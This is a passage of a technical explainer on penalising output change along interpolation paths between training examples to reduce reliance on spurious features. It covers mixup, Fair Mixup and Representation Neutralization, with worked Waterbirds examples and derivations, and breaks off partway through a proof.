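# Penalising output change along interpolations between training examples to suppress spurious correlations

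## Background: spurious correlations, group gaps and mixup

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but that a model should not rely on. Classifiers readily learn such links because they help predict the training labels. To counter this, two teams of researchers proposed in 2021 adding a penalty to the training loss for changes in the model's prediction as one training example is gradually blended into another. Their methods draw on earlier work on measuring how differently a classifier treats different groups, and on mixup, which creates new training examples from existing ones.

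### A bird classifier that relies on the background

Suppose a program sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds (gulls, mallards, pelicans) and landbirds (the rest). The photograph is the input and the correct answer is its label. A feature is any property of the input that could help to predict the label, such as the shape of the bill or the colour of the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The background does not change the correct label, but a model that used only the background would get 95% of the training pictures right.

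The background is the sensitive attribute here, meaning the feature that predictions should not depend on. In fairness research the sensitive attribute is more often gender or race, but the mathematics is the same. A group is a set of examples that share a value of the sensitive attribute (all pictures with water behind the bird) or, more finely, both that value and a label (waterbirds on land). The Waterbirds dataset has four groups of the finer kind. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, describe such a feature as spurious because its link to the label varies from one dataset to the next. If half the birds of each kind were pictured over water, the background would not help predict the label, but the bill would predict it as well as before.

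Standard training has no means of telling these features apart. It goes by the technical name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it adjusts the model f so as to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Every example has the same weight, so a small group has very little weight in total. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training pictures (1.2%) show a waterbird on land, so a model could get all of them wrong and still reach an average accuracy of almost 99%.

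Sagawa and colleagues measured this effect in a ResNet-50, a common image classifier of the time, trained in the standard way. Its accuracy on new pictures was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. The gap didn't show up in training accuracy, because the network classified every training picture correctly, including those from rare groups. Presumably it had memorised the few atypical pictures individually and used the scenery for the rest.

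A low score on a rare group might have other causes, such as those particular birds being hard to recognise. Mansouri (2026) ruled this out in *Fisher-Glass Learning* by testing the same birds on different backgrounds. He cut each bird out of test pictures of waterbirds on water and pasted it onto a new water background and onto a land background. Networks with standard training (MobileNetV3-small, five training runs) correctly classified 93.2% of the pictures with a new water background but 40.6% of those with a land background, which is worse than chance. Both versions were cut and pasted in the same way, so traces of the editing cannot explain the difference. For landbirds on land, the corresponding drop was 26.7 percentage points.

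### Three ways to measure the problem

Suppose the model's output f(x) is its predicted probability that the picture shows a waterbird, and we classify the picture as "waterbird" when f(x) is above 0.5. The predictions below are invented.

| Group | Predicted probabilities | Average | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.85 | 4 of 4 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 2 of 2 |
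| Waterbirds on land | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 of 2 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.10 | 4 of 4 |

The model gets 11 of 12 pictures right, or 92%.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the average predictions for the two values of the sensitive attribute, whatever the labels:

DP gap = | average f(x) on water − average f(x) on land |

The six predictions on water add up to 4.2 and average 0.70. The six on land add up to 1.2 and average 0.20, so the gap is 0.50.

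The equalized odds gap is the sum of the same difference calculated separately for each true label. The difference is 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 among waterbirds and 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 among landbirds, so the gap is 0.75. With two labels the gap can be as high as 2, so it is not directly comparable with the demographic parity gap. *Fair Mixup* (Chuang and Mroueh, 2021) uses both formulas in this form.

Worst-group accuracy is simply the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Here it is 50%, for the waterbirds on land.

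These measures can disagree. A perfect classifier would output 1 for each waterbird and 0 for each landbird. On the twelve pictures above, it would average 0.67 on water and 0.33 on land, because more of the birds on water are waterbirds. Its equalized odds gap would be zero and its worst-group accuracy 100%, but its demographic parity gap would be 0.33. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Among their objections to demographic parity was that a perfect predictor violates it whenever the label is correlated with the attribute. They also pointed out that a lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one population and unqualified ones from another, provided the acceptance rates match.

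Equalized odds also has a loophole. A model that outputs 0.6 for every picture has a gap of zero on both measures but is useless, with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A small gap therefore means little unless the accuracy is also known. The gaps are also looser than the principles they stand for. Hardt and colleagues required the prediction to be statistically independent of the attribute, given the true label. The gaps compare only averages, so predictions of 0 and 1 in one group and 0.5 and 0.5 in another produce a gap of zero.

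Worst-group accuracy has a different limitation, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each prediction falls. If the prediction for the misclassified waterbird on land rose from 0.2 to 0.48, both gaps would shrink but worst-group accuracy would stay at 50%. Improving one measure therefore does not guarantee improving another.

### Regularisers, encoders and heads

A regulariser is anything that narrows the range of models that training can arrive at. In its most familiar form it is an extra term in the quantity to be minimised:

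average loss + γ · C(f)

C(f) is some undesirable property of the model, and γ sets how heavily it counts. In weight decay, the textbook case, C(f) measures the size of the network's internal weights. Using the demographic parity gap as C(f) gives a gap penalty, which would add 0.50γ to the average loss of the model in the table. A gap penalty compares two group averages but does not measure how the model behaves on inputs in between, so a path penalty is used for that.

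These methods also differ in which part of the network they act on. A neural network transforms its input layer by layer, and its designer can choose a layer at which to split it into two parts. The first part, the encoder g, turns the input x into a representation g(x), a list of numbers that summarises the picture. The second part, the classification head h, turns the representation into a prediction, so the whole model is f(x) = h(g(x)). The head is often only the last layer or the last few.

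### Mixup and manifold mixup

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on weighted averages of examples in place of the examples themselves. Draw two training examples at random, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1. The new example is

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Mixup averages labels as well as inputs, so each label must be a list of numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. It averages images pixel by pixel.

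Suppose a picture has three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A waterbird has pixels (0.8, 0.2, 0.6) and label (1, 0), and a landbird has pixels (0.3, 0.7, 0.1) and label (0, 1). With λ = 0.7, the first pixel of the blend is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. The other two are 0.35 and 0.45, and the label is (0.7, 0.3). Training pushes the model to predict "70% waterbird" for this picture. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the blends form a straight line from the landbird to the waterbird, called the interpolation path.

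During training, mixup draws the mixing weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on α. At α = 1, every weight is equally likely. As α approaches 0, nearly all weights fall close to 0 or 1, and mixup approaches standard training. Zhang and colleagues argued that mixup makes a model's output change roughly linearly between training examples, with fewer erratic swings. The method has hardly changed since, and *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) gives the same formula and rationale. However, the formula does not take sensitive attributes into account, and plain mixup can increase a model's reliance on them.

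No camera pointed at a bird would produce an even blend of a gull and a sparrow. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) base their account of mixup on this kind of invalid input in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. They call the set of all valid inputs the data manifold, which is a small part of all possible pixel arrangements, and describe mixup as a regulariser that constrains the model outside it. A blend can still land on the manifold by accident and conflict with real data. For example, the average of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8. Mixup labels it half 1 and half 5, but real 8s in the training set are labelled 8, so no model can fit both. Guo and colleagues named this manifold intrusion and showed that it leads to underfitting, where a model cannot fit even its own training data. Pixel-by-pixel blending causes a related problem in medical imaging,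 where combining two patients' anatomy can produce a clinically implausible picture (*GeMix*, 2025).

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, moved the blending inside the network. At each training step their procedure picks a layer at random, runs two batches of examples up to that layer, averages the two sets of representations, and sends the result through the remaining layers. With the network cut at the chosen layer, the prediction is

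h(λg(x₁) + (1 − λ)g(x₂))

and the target is λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂, as before. If the layer picked happens to be the input itself, this is ordinary mixup. The reasoning is that deeper layers encode higher-level content, so that a point halfway between two representations is more likely to mean something than a point halfway between two grids of pixels. The loss also updates the encoder, which can therefore learn to arrange its representations so that blends and labels agree. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Verma and colleagues reported a test error of 4.83% without mixing, 3.82% with mixup and 2.95% with manifold mixup for one 18-layer network. Those are average errors from 2018, with no breakdown by group.

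Blending inside the network reduces the problem of unreal examples but doesn't eliminate it. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) notes that intrusion can arise in both versions, because nothing guarantees that the learned representations have a suitable shape. In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made intrusion visible by blending the representations of pairs of sentences and having a large language model turn each blend back into readable text. They kept the language model fixed and trained a small adaptor network to convert the representations into input it could use. An even blend of "What is the Milky Way?" (a request for a description) and "What year was Mercury discovered?" (a request for a number) produced "What is the name of this planet?", which belongs to neither category. Such mismatches were most common near equal weights and rarer when one sentence dominated.

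The test probably overstates the problem somewhat, because a language model that writes ordinary sentences will tend to write one that fits a single category. Still, when Kong and colleagues replaced each blended label with one chosen for the decoded sentence, accuracy rose at every mixing weight they tried, so the mismatch does seem to be harmful. The same concern applies to a penalty on the model's output along an interpolation path. Most points on the path are not real inputs, so good behaviour there need not mean good behaviour on real photographs or sentences.

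### The datasets that recur

Four datasets are common in this research. Adult contains records of over 40,000 people from the 1994 US Census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, usually with gender as the sensitive attribute. CelebA contains images of celebrity faces. In the version used by Sagawa and colleagues, the label is hair colour (blond or dark), the sensitive attribute is gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Waterbirds is the set of pasted birds described above. CivilComments contains 450,000 online comments, each labelled as toxic or not and annotated for mentions of eight demographic identities. It is based on comments that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released with crowd workers' identity annotations in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

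CivilComments has sixteen groups, more than the others, because each of its eight identities is split into toxic and non-toxic comments, as *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains. A model that treats any mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity will do badly on at least one group. In the baseline experiments of *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection that includes CivilComments, a language model with standard training reached 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues reported 94.8% and 41.1%.

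## How the penalties on output change are built

A gap penalty is the most direct way to make a classifier treat two groups alike. It adds the difference between their average predictions to the training loss:

average loss + γ · | average f(x) in group 0 − average f(x) in group 1 |

Groups 0 and 1 are the two values of the sensitive attribute, such as water and land backgrounds. The equalized odds gap can replace this difference. Computing the loss and the gap on the whole dataset for every model update would take too long, so training estimates them on a batch, a random sample of a few dozen to a thousand examples.

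The penalty depends only on the average prediction for each background. In the table of twelve invented bird pictures, the average is 0.70 on water and 0.20 on land, so the penalty pushes all six predictions on water down and all six on land up, each with the same force. It pushes down the correct prediction of 0.9 for a waterbird on water as hard as the 0.4 for a landbird on water, and only the ordinary loss counteracts this effect on the correct predictions.

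Chuang and Mroueh also worried that a model could satisfy the penalty on its training examples and still have a large gap on new ones. They therefore designed Fair Mixup to control the model's output between the groups as well as within them.

### Fair Mixup: measuring the whole path

Fair Mixup works with pairs made of one example from each group. Call the example from group 0 x₀ and the one from group 1 x₁. A blend that gives weight t to the second is (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. Averaging the model's output over all such pairs gives a single curve:

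μ(t) = average of f((1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁)

At t = 0 every blend is an example from group 0, so μ(0) is that group's average prediction. Likewise, μ(1) is the average prediction for group 1. For the twelve bird pictures, μ would start at 0.70 (water) and end at 0.20 (land). Between those endpoints, μ depends on how the model responds to pictures that blend the two scenes.

The demographic parity gap is the distance between the two ends of this curve. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that distance equals the sum of all the small changes along the way, which is the integral of the derivative μ′(t):

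DP gap = | μ(1) − μ(0) | = | ∫₀¹ μ′(t) dt |

Fair Mixup moves the absolute value inside the integral:

path penalty = ∫₀¹ | μ′(t) | dt

Rises and falls in the average prediction μ cancel in the gap but add up in the path penalty. Suppose μ starts at 0.50, climbs steadily to 0.70 halfway and then drops steadily to 0.52 at the end. The gap is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02, which looks almost perfect, but the path penalty is 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38. Chuang and Mroueh describe the path penalty as the arc length of the curve, meaning the total distance that μ travels up and down.

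A path is never shorter than the distance between its ends, so a path penalty of zero guarantees a gap of zero on the same examples. The reverse does not hold, as the example shows. If μ only rises or only falls, the path penalty equals the gap, and Fair Mixup has no advantage over a gap penalty. This is always the case for a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, because its μ is a straight line. The two can differ only if μ curves between the groups, as it can for a neural network. Chuang and Mroueh saw this in practice when they plotted μ for classifiers of online comments. Those trained with a gap penalty had paths shaped like an upside-down U.

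A model's average output can change along the path between two groups even if it is the same at both ends. The argument for penalising such changes is that a model that ignores the attribute should give the same average output while one group gradually turns into the other. Requiring this at every point on the path constrains the model more than requiring it only at the ends, so the model has fewer ways to close the gap on the training sample by accident. But most blends are not real inputs, so some of the changes the penalty removes may never have affected a real prediction.

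### How Fair Mixup trains a model

Training needs the slope μ′(t) in a form that a program can compute. Because each path is a straight line, the chain rule gives it directly:

μ′(t) = average of ∇f(x̃) · (x₁ − x₀), where x̃ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

∇f(x̃) is the model's gradient at the blend, a list of the rates at which the output changes as each input feature increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose a picture with a water background has the pixels (0.8, 0.2, 0.6), one with a land background has (0.3, 0.7, 0.1), and the gradient at their blend is (0.4, 0.1, −0.2). Subtracting the first picture from the second gives (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5), so the slope for this pair is −0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10 = −0.05.

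Older regularisers penalise the size of the gradient in every direction, for example to make a model less sensitive to tampering with its input. Fair Mixup penalises only the output's slope along the lines that connect the groups, and it averages this slope over pairs before taking the absolute value. If the output rises along one pair's path and falls by as much along another's, the two slopes cancel and the penalty is zero.

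In the equalized odds version, both members of a pair have the same true label. One path penalty covers the positive examples, another covers the negative ones, and training uses their sum. The choice between demographic parity and equalized odds makes a large difference when the label and the attribute are correlated. A perfect classifier of the twelve bird pictures has a demographic parity gap of 0.33. Its demographic parity path would be at least that long, so the penalty would push the classifier away from the correct answers. Its equalized odds paths could have length zero, because a waterbird is still a waterbird when the background changes.

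To reduce the problem of unreal blends, Chuang and Mroueh also built a version on manifold mixup, which blends representations instead of inputs:

μ(t) = average of h((1 − t)g(x₀) + t·g(x₁))

Blending representations instead of inputs changes the path between two examples but not its ends, because an unblended representation still gives the model's ordinary prediction. For photographs of faces, the researchers blended near the end of an 18-layer image network, just before the layer that averages each feature over the picture. For online comments, they used the language model BERT as a fixed encoder that turns each comment into 768 numbers. For the Adult census records, they blended only the raw inputs, since they judged their small network too shallow to form meaningful representations. When the encoder is free to learn, as it was for the faces, training can also shorten the path by moving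 the two groups' representations closer together. This can't happen with a fixed encoder, because training then changes only the head.

On Adult, one step of training with the demographic parity version goes as follows:

1. Draw 500 examples from each group.
2. Compute the usual loss on these 1,000 original examples.
3. Draw a single t, pair the examples across the groups and blend every pair with that t.
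4. Average the slope over the blends, take the absolute value and multiply it by γ.
5. Add this to the usual loss and adjust the model's weights to reduce the sum.

Each training step penalises the slope at one random point t on the path instead of computing the integral. If every t is equally likely, the average penalty over many steps matches the integral, apart from a small upward bias. This bias arises because sampling noise usually makes a batch's average slope nonzero even when the true slope is zero, and taking the absolute value makes the penalty positive whether the noise is positive or negative.

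Fair Mixup blends training examples as mixup does, but it gives the blends no labels and leaves them out of the usual loss. Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, separated the method into three components to see how each contributes to its success or failure: batches with equal numbers from each group, blended points, and a fairness penalty on those points. They found that Fair Mixup as a whole worsened results in nearly all of their tests with many groups.

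The first component, balanced batches, is not part of the penalty formula but could have a large effect by itself. For equalized odds, Chuang and Mroueh drew 250 examples for each combination of attribute and label. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training examples but would make up 25% of such a batch. A comparison with standard training on ordinary batches would therefore measure the combined effect of the resampling and the path penalty.

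### Representation Neutralization: retraining only the head

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) introduced Representation Neutralization for Fairness (RNF) in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*. RNF leaves the encoder unchanged and trains the head not to use an attribute such as gender, even though the representation still contains it. They argued that removing every trace of the attribute from the representation is difficult, and that trying to do so may also remove information the task needs.

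RNF begins with standard training of the whole network. The result, which is presumably biased, serves as the "teacher". RNF then freezes the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and retrains the head. For each example in a batch, the program picks at random another example from the same batch that has the same label but a different value of the attribute. The encoder turns the two into representations z₁ and z₂, and the teacher's predictions for them are p₁ and p₂. The head receives the midpoint of the representations, and its target is the midpoint of the predictions:

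midpoint loss = ( h(½z₁ + ½z₂) − (½p₁ + ½p₂) )²

Du and colleagues call the averaged representation "neutralized". They plotted the representations of 500 people from the Adult dataset in two dimensions and found men mostly in one region and women mostly in another. The midpoints of mixed-gender pairs fell between the two regions, where gender is harder to tell, but high and low earners remained distinguishable.

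The true label determines only which examples may form a pair and does not enter the target directly. If the teacher gives a high-earning man a 90% chance of a high income and a high-earning woman 60%, the target for their midpoint is 75% without softening. To soften the target, the program divides the teacher's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At T = 2, the 90% becomes 75% and the 60% becomes 55%, so the target is 65%. At T = 5, they become 61% and 52%, and the target is about 56%. Du and colleagues used T = 2 for Adult and CelebA, and T = 5 for MEPS, a US survey of medical spending. On MEPS, the model predicts who uses health care heavily, and race is the sensitive attribute.

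Softening discourages overconfident predictions, but it also pulls every prediction towards 50%. That alone would shrink a gap between average probabilities without changing any decision. Du and colleagues avoided this problem in their evaluation by measuring fairness on the final yes-or-no predictions.

Training on midpoints alone cannot make the head ignore the attribute. Suppose the representation contains the attribute as a number that is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, so that every midpoint has the value 0.5. A head that outputs 0.65 regardless of the attribute fits a target of 0.65 at the midpoint, but so does a head whose output rises linearly from 0.45 for one group to 0.85 for the other. Real representations are more complicated, so midpoints may constrain the head somewhat more than this, but another constraint is still needed to keep the outputs for the two groups close.

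That is the job of the smoothing loss, which is RNF's path penalty. It compares the head's output at the midpoint with its output at four blends closer to one of the two examples:

smoothing loss = Σ | h(λz₁ + (1 − λ)z₂) − h(½z₁ + ½z₂) |, for λ = 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in class probabilities. With two classes, a rise of 0.1 in one probability means a fall of 0.1 in the other, so the change counts as 0.2. The total loss is the midpoint loss plus a weight times the smoothing loss, and raising the weight improves fairness but lowers accuracy. The four blends lie on the half of the path nearer to z₁, but each example in the batch is used as z₁ in turn, so other pairs cover the opposite direction. Neither loss uses the unblended representations, at λ = 1, which the head receives once the model is in use, so RNF relies on the head behaving at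 λ = 1 much as it does at 0.9.

RNF is easier to compute than Fair Mixup because it needs the head's output at five blends per pair and no gradients with respect to the input. Its pairing fails more easily, though, because a suitable partner has to be in the same batch. Du and colleagues used batches of 64 for tabular data and 390 for images. On the Waterbirds dataset, which they did not use, a random batch of 64 would contain no waterbird on land almost half the time, leaving the waterbirds on water without a partner. With three groups, RNF blends three representations at a time and compares blends in random proportions with the blend in equal proportions.

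### Guessing the sensitive attribute

Fair Mixup needs the attribute label of every training example, and so does RNF as described so far. Du and colleagues name Fair Mixup as the work most similar to theirs and regard this requirement as its main limitation, since records of race or gender are often unavailable. They therefore added a way to guess the attribute using a second model, which they train to be more biased than the first.

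The second model uses generalized cross entropy, a loss with a setting q between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − pᵧ^q) / q

Here pᵧ is the probability the model gives the correct label. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log pᵧ. For larger q, each example's ordinary influence on training is multiplied by pᵧ^q, so examples the model already gets right count for relatively more. At q = 0.6, the value for MEPS, the factor is 0.94 for an example with pᵧ = 0.9 and 0.25 for one with pᵧ = 0.1. Standard training gives extra weight to examples the model gets wrong. This loss reduces that extra weight, so the model learns whatever pattern easily fits most of the data, which may well be the spurious one.

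The program guesses each person's group from the biased model's confidence. Among people who actually have a high income, it assigns those with confident predictions to the privileged group and the rest to the unprivileged group. Among people with a low income, it does the opposite. The reasoning is that a model biased in favour of men will be surer of a man's high income and of a woman's low one.

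The model behaves this way on average. On Adult, its probability for the desirable label was 0.078 higher for men than for women among people who truly had that label. Its probability for the undesirable label was 0.113 higher for women. On MEPS, the corresponding differences between white and non-white people were 0.128 and 0.075. Du and colleagues considered these differences large enough to use, but they are modest on a scale from 0 to 1. Unless confidence varies very little within each group, many individual guesses must be wrong.

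Since RNF only pairs examples with the same label, the names of the groups don't affect it. It pairs high-confidence predictions with low-confidence ones. The low confidence may be due to a person's gender, but it may also be due to an unusual career or a missing entry in the record. The method still depends on some real attribute labels, because Du and colleagues chose the cut-off between high and low confidence by the balance of fairness and accuracy on a validation set, the examples set aside for tuning. Measuring fairness there requires knowing each person's group.

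### Both penalties on four points

The two methods differ most in when they take the absolute value. Fair Mixup averages the change over all pairs first, while RNF takes the absolute value for each pair and then averages. A tiny dataset is enough to show how much this order matters.

A small example has four inputs, all waterbirds, so they have the same label. The legitimate feature x₁ is 1 if the bird's webbed feet are visible and 0 otherwise, and the sensitive attribute a is 0 for a water background and 1 for land. The four inputs (x₁, a) are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The encoder passes its input on unchanged, so g(x) = x. Each of the two birds on water can be paired with each of the two on land, which gives four pairs with different backgrounds. Because all four birds share a label, Fair Mixup's demographic parity and equalized odds versions give the same result.

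The first example is a model that uses only the background, f = 0.2 + 0.6a. Both methods penalise it. Its average prediction is 0.2 on water and 0.8 on land, and μ rises in a straight line between them, so the gap and Fair Mixup's path penalty are both 0.60. The smoothing loss is positive for every pair. When the output changes steadily by 0.6 from one end to the other, the outputs at the four blends differ from the output at the midpoint by 0.06, 0.12, 0.18 and 0.24. These add up to 0.60, or 1.20 with both class probabilities counted.

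By contrast, a model that uses only the feet, f = 0.2 + 0.6x₁, ignores the background. Half of the birds on each background have visible feet, so μ stays at 0.5 along the path and Fair Mixup's penalty is zero. If both birds in a pair have visible feet, or neither does, the output doesn't change and RNF's smoothing loss is also zero. In the other two pairs, only one bird has visible feet, so the output changes by 0.6 and the loss is 1.20. The average over the four pairs is 0.60. RNF therefore penalises the model for using a legitimate feature, only because that feature differs between some of the paired birds.

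The third model combines the two features:

f = 0.2 + 0.6(x₁ + a − 2x₁a)

Its output is 0.2 when x₁ and a are equal and 0.8 when they differ. Moving a bird with hidden feet from water to land raises the prediction by 0.6, and moving a bird with visible feet lowers it by 0.6. Every prediction depends heavily on the background. However, the average is 0.5 on both backgrounds, so the gap is zero. The same holds all along the path:

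| Pair (water → land) | Output along the path | Smoothing loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) → (0, 1) | 0.2 + 0.6t | 1.20 |
| (1, 0) → (1, 1) | 0.8 − 0.6t | 1.20 |
| (0, 0) → (1, 1) | 0.2 + 1.2t(1 − t) | 0.72 |
| (1, 0) → (0, 1) | 0.8 − 1.2t(1 − t) | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.96 |

The changes in output in the first two rows cancel at every t, as do those in the next two, so μ stays at 0.5. Fair Mixup's penalty is therefore zero, even though the model changes all four of its predictions when the background changes. The smoothing loss averages 0.96, so it detects the dependence on the background.

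Neither penalty cleanly separates the good model from the bad ones. Fair Mixup gives the second and third models the same score. RNF ranks the three sensibly, at 1.20, 0.60 and 0.96, but the harmless model's penalty is still half that of the worst one. Raising RNF's weight also makes the head lose legitimate features.

Fair Mixup's penalty is zero for the harmless model only because the four points are balanced. Suppose the feet are visible in a quarter of the pictures on water and three quarters of those on land, perhaps because water hides them. The model's output would then average 0.35 on water and 0.65 on land, giving a penalty of 0.30, even though the output still doesn't depend on the scenery. So Fair Mixup also penalises the use of legitimate features, but only to the extent that those features differ between the groups on average.

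RNF would do worse if it had to guess the attribute. If the biased model's confidence depended on the feet, the guessed groups would be birds with visible feet and birds with hidden feet. All four pairs would then differ in the legitimate feature, and the harmless model's smoothing loss would double to 1.20. The model that uses only the background would have a loss of 0.60 under the same pairing, which would reverse the ranking of the two models.

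Pairing only birds that are alike in everything except the background would solve the problem in this example, because the smoothing loss would be zero for the harmless model and 1.20 for the two others. With real photographs, nobody has a list of the other relevant features to match on. *Fair-CDA* (2023) pursues the same goal by training the network to split its representation into sensitive and non-sensitive features, then varying only the sensitive ones, by random amounts, in the direction of the other group. On the four points, this would mean holding x₁ fixed and changing a. The method depends on a good split, because any legitimate information that ends up among the sensitive features is suppressed too.

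### Flat paths in ordinary mixup

The averaged labels in ordinary mixup have an effect similar to a penalty on output change, although its loss has no such term. Between a landbird (label 0) and a waterbird (label 1), the target rises steadily from 0 to 1, and the model's output has to rise with it to keep the loss low. Between two examples with the same label, such as two waterbirds, the target doesn't change, so the loss is lowest when the output is constant too.

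Mixup between examples with the same label works like a path penalty, but it also requires the constant output to match the correct label. A path penalty alone is zero for any constant output, including a useless 0.5 for every picture. Mixup needs no gradients or separate penalty term. Like RNF, it flattens the output along every feature that differs between the two examples, including legitimate ones.

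Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, arrived at a compatible result by a more general route. They approximated the mixup loss by a quadratic formula and showed that it amounts to standard training on slightly shrunken data plus several penalty terms. With squared error as the loss, one of these terms is the squared distance between the model's gradient and a target slope:

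J = Σyx · Σxx⁻¹

Σyx measures how the labels vary together with the inputs, and Σxx how the inputs vary among themselves. J is essentially the slope of the best-fitting straight line through the training data. If all labels are equal, Σyx and J are both zero, so the term penalises the gradient itself. This matches the interpretation that same-label pairs push the network towards constant output along the path between them. The formula is an approximation, but when Carratino and colleagues trained a small image network on it, leaving out one numerically unstable term, the network performed much like one trained with mixup.

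For a dataset with several labels, J is not zero. It comes entirely from the training data, so if the background helps to predict the label in that data, the target slope can partly reflect the background. The twelve bird pictures form 66 pairs. In 16 of these, the two birds have the same label but different backgrounds, and the constant target discourages the model from using the background. Another 16 pair a waterbird on water with a landbird on land. In these, the label and the background change together, so a model that follows the background fits the target as well as one that follows the bird.

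Mixup can increase a model's sensitivity, which an explicit path penalty never rewards. *MixupE* (Zou, Verma and colleagues, 2022) expands the mixup loss into a series of terms that contain the model's rates of change in the direction of other training examples. The leading term can be negative, and minimising the loss then increases the rate of change. Zou and colleagues observed negative values early in training for two image networks on CIFAR-10. Mixup is presumably meant to cause some of this increase, since a network that barely distinguishes a cat from a truck has to learn to change its output between them. Zou and colleagues regarded the increase as unintended and added a version of the term with an absolute value. Fair Mixup also uses an absolute value, to stop rises and falls from cancelling. The term added in *MixupE* does not distinguish between groups, so it restrains change in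 the direction of the average training example, whatever its attribute.

Mixup's well-known gains in average accuracy do not come from the flat paths. When Zhang and colleagues blended only images of the same class on CIFAR-10, the test error was 5.23% at best, compared with 5.18% for standard training and 4.24% for full mixup, each with the better of two weight-decay settings. They drew the same-class pairs at random, so the flattening did not target any particular feature. RNF and the equalized odds version of Fair Mixup instead choose same-label pairs that differ in the sensitive attribute, so that attribute is always among the features that vary along the path.

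## What the proofs show about which features are suppressed

Chuang and Mroueh proved two results about the trained model, one for the gap penalty and one for Fair Mixup's path penalty. Both results concern a model much simpler than the networks in their experiments. This model can be solved exactly, so the solutions show which features each penalty suppresses.

The model computes a list of features Φ(x) from the input and gives each one a weight, so that f(x) = v · Φ(x). Training adjusts the weights v and leaves the features alone. The output is a score, and a higher score makes "waterbird" more likely. The label y is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and the loss is −y · f(x), which keeps falling as the score moves in the right direction. If both labels are equally common, the average loss depends on the data only through the label direction:

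d = average features of waterbirds − average features of landbirds

The groups differ along another direction:

g = average features on water − average features on land

### Proposition 2: the gap penalty

The gap between the groups' average scores is |v · g|. Chuang and Mroueh squared it to make the problem solvable by hand. Up to a constant factor that the weights can absorb, training then minimises

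−v · d + (γ/2)(v · g)² + (κ/2)|v|²

Here γ is the weight of the gap penalty, and the last term is weight decay, with weight κ. Without weight decay, the model could usually lower this loss forever by making v larger. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

−d + γ(v · g)g + κv = 0

Taking the dot product with g gives v · g, and putting that back into the equation gives Proposition 2:

v = (1/κ) · [ d − g · (d · g) / (|g|² + κ/γ) ]

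The formula shrinks the part of the label direction d that lies along g to a fraction κ/(κ + γ|g|²) of its original size and leaves the part at right angles to g unchanged. Chuang and Mroueh call this a soft projection.

Suppose the two features are a bill score and a water score, and waterbirds average 1 higher on both, so d = (1, 1). Let γ = 9 and κ = 1. Without the gap penalty, the solution is v = (1, 1). If the groups differ only in the water score, so that g = (0, 1), then the fraction is 1/(1 + 9) and the solution is (1, 0.1). As intended, the penalty reduces the weight on the water score to a tenth and leaves the weight on the bill score unchanged.

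Now suppose the birds on water also have higher bill scores, so that g = (1, 1). All of d now lies along g, and |g|² = 2, so the fraction is 1/(1 + 18). The solution is (1/19, 1/19), so the penalty has suppressed the useful feature as much as the unwanted one. Every score is a nineteenth of what it was, so the birds stay in the same order and a cut-off scaled by the same factor gives the same decisions. The gap in average scores has nevertheless fallen from 2 to about 0.11.

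### Proposition 3: the path penalty

For the path penalty, let m(t) be the average of Φ over all the blends at point t on the path. The average output is μ(t) = v · m(t), and its slope is v · m′(t). Chuang and Mroueh again squared the penalty, this time inside the integral:

∫₀¹ (v · m′(t))² dt = v · Dv, where D = ∫₀¹ m′(t) m′(t)ᵀ dt

D is a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the integral of the slope of average feature i times the slope of average feature j. Proposition 3 gives the solution:

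v = (γD + κI)⁻¹ d

I is the identity matrix. The gap penalty has the same solution with ggᵀ, which covers only one direction, in place of D. The path penalty can therefore shrink the weights along several directions, by amounts that depend on how fast the average features move along the path.

If the features are linear in the input, Φ(x) = Ax + b, the average over the blends is the blend of the averages:

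m(t) = (1 − t)m(0) + t · m(1)

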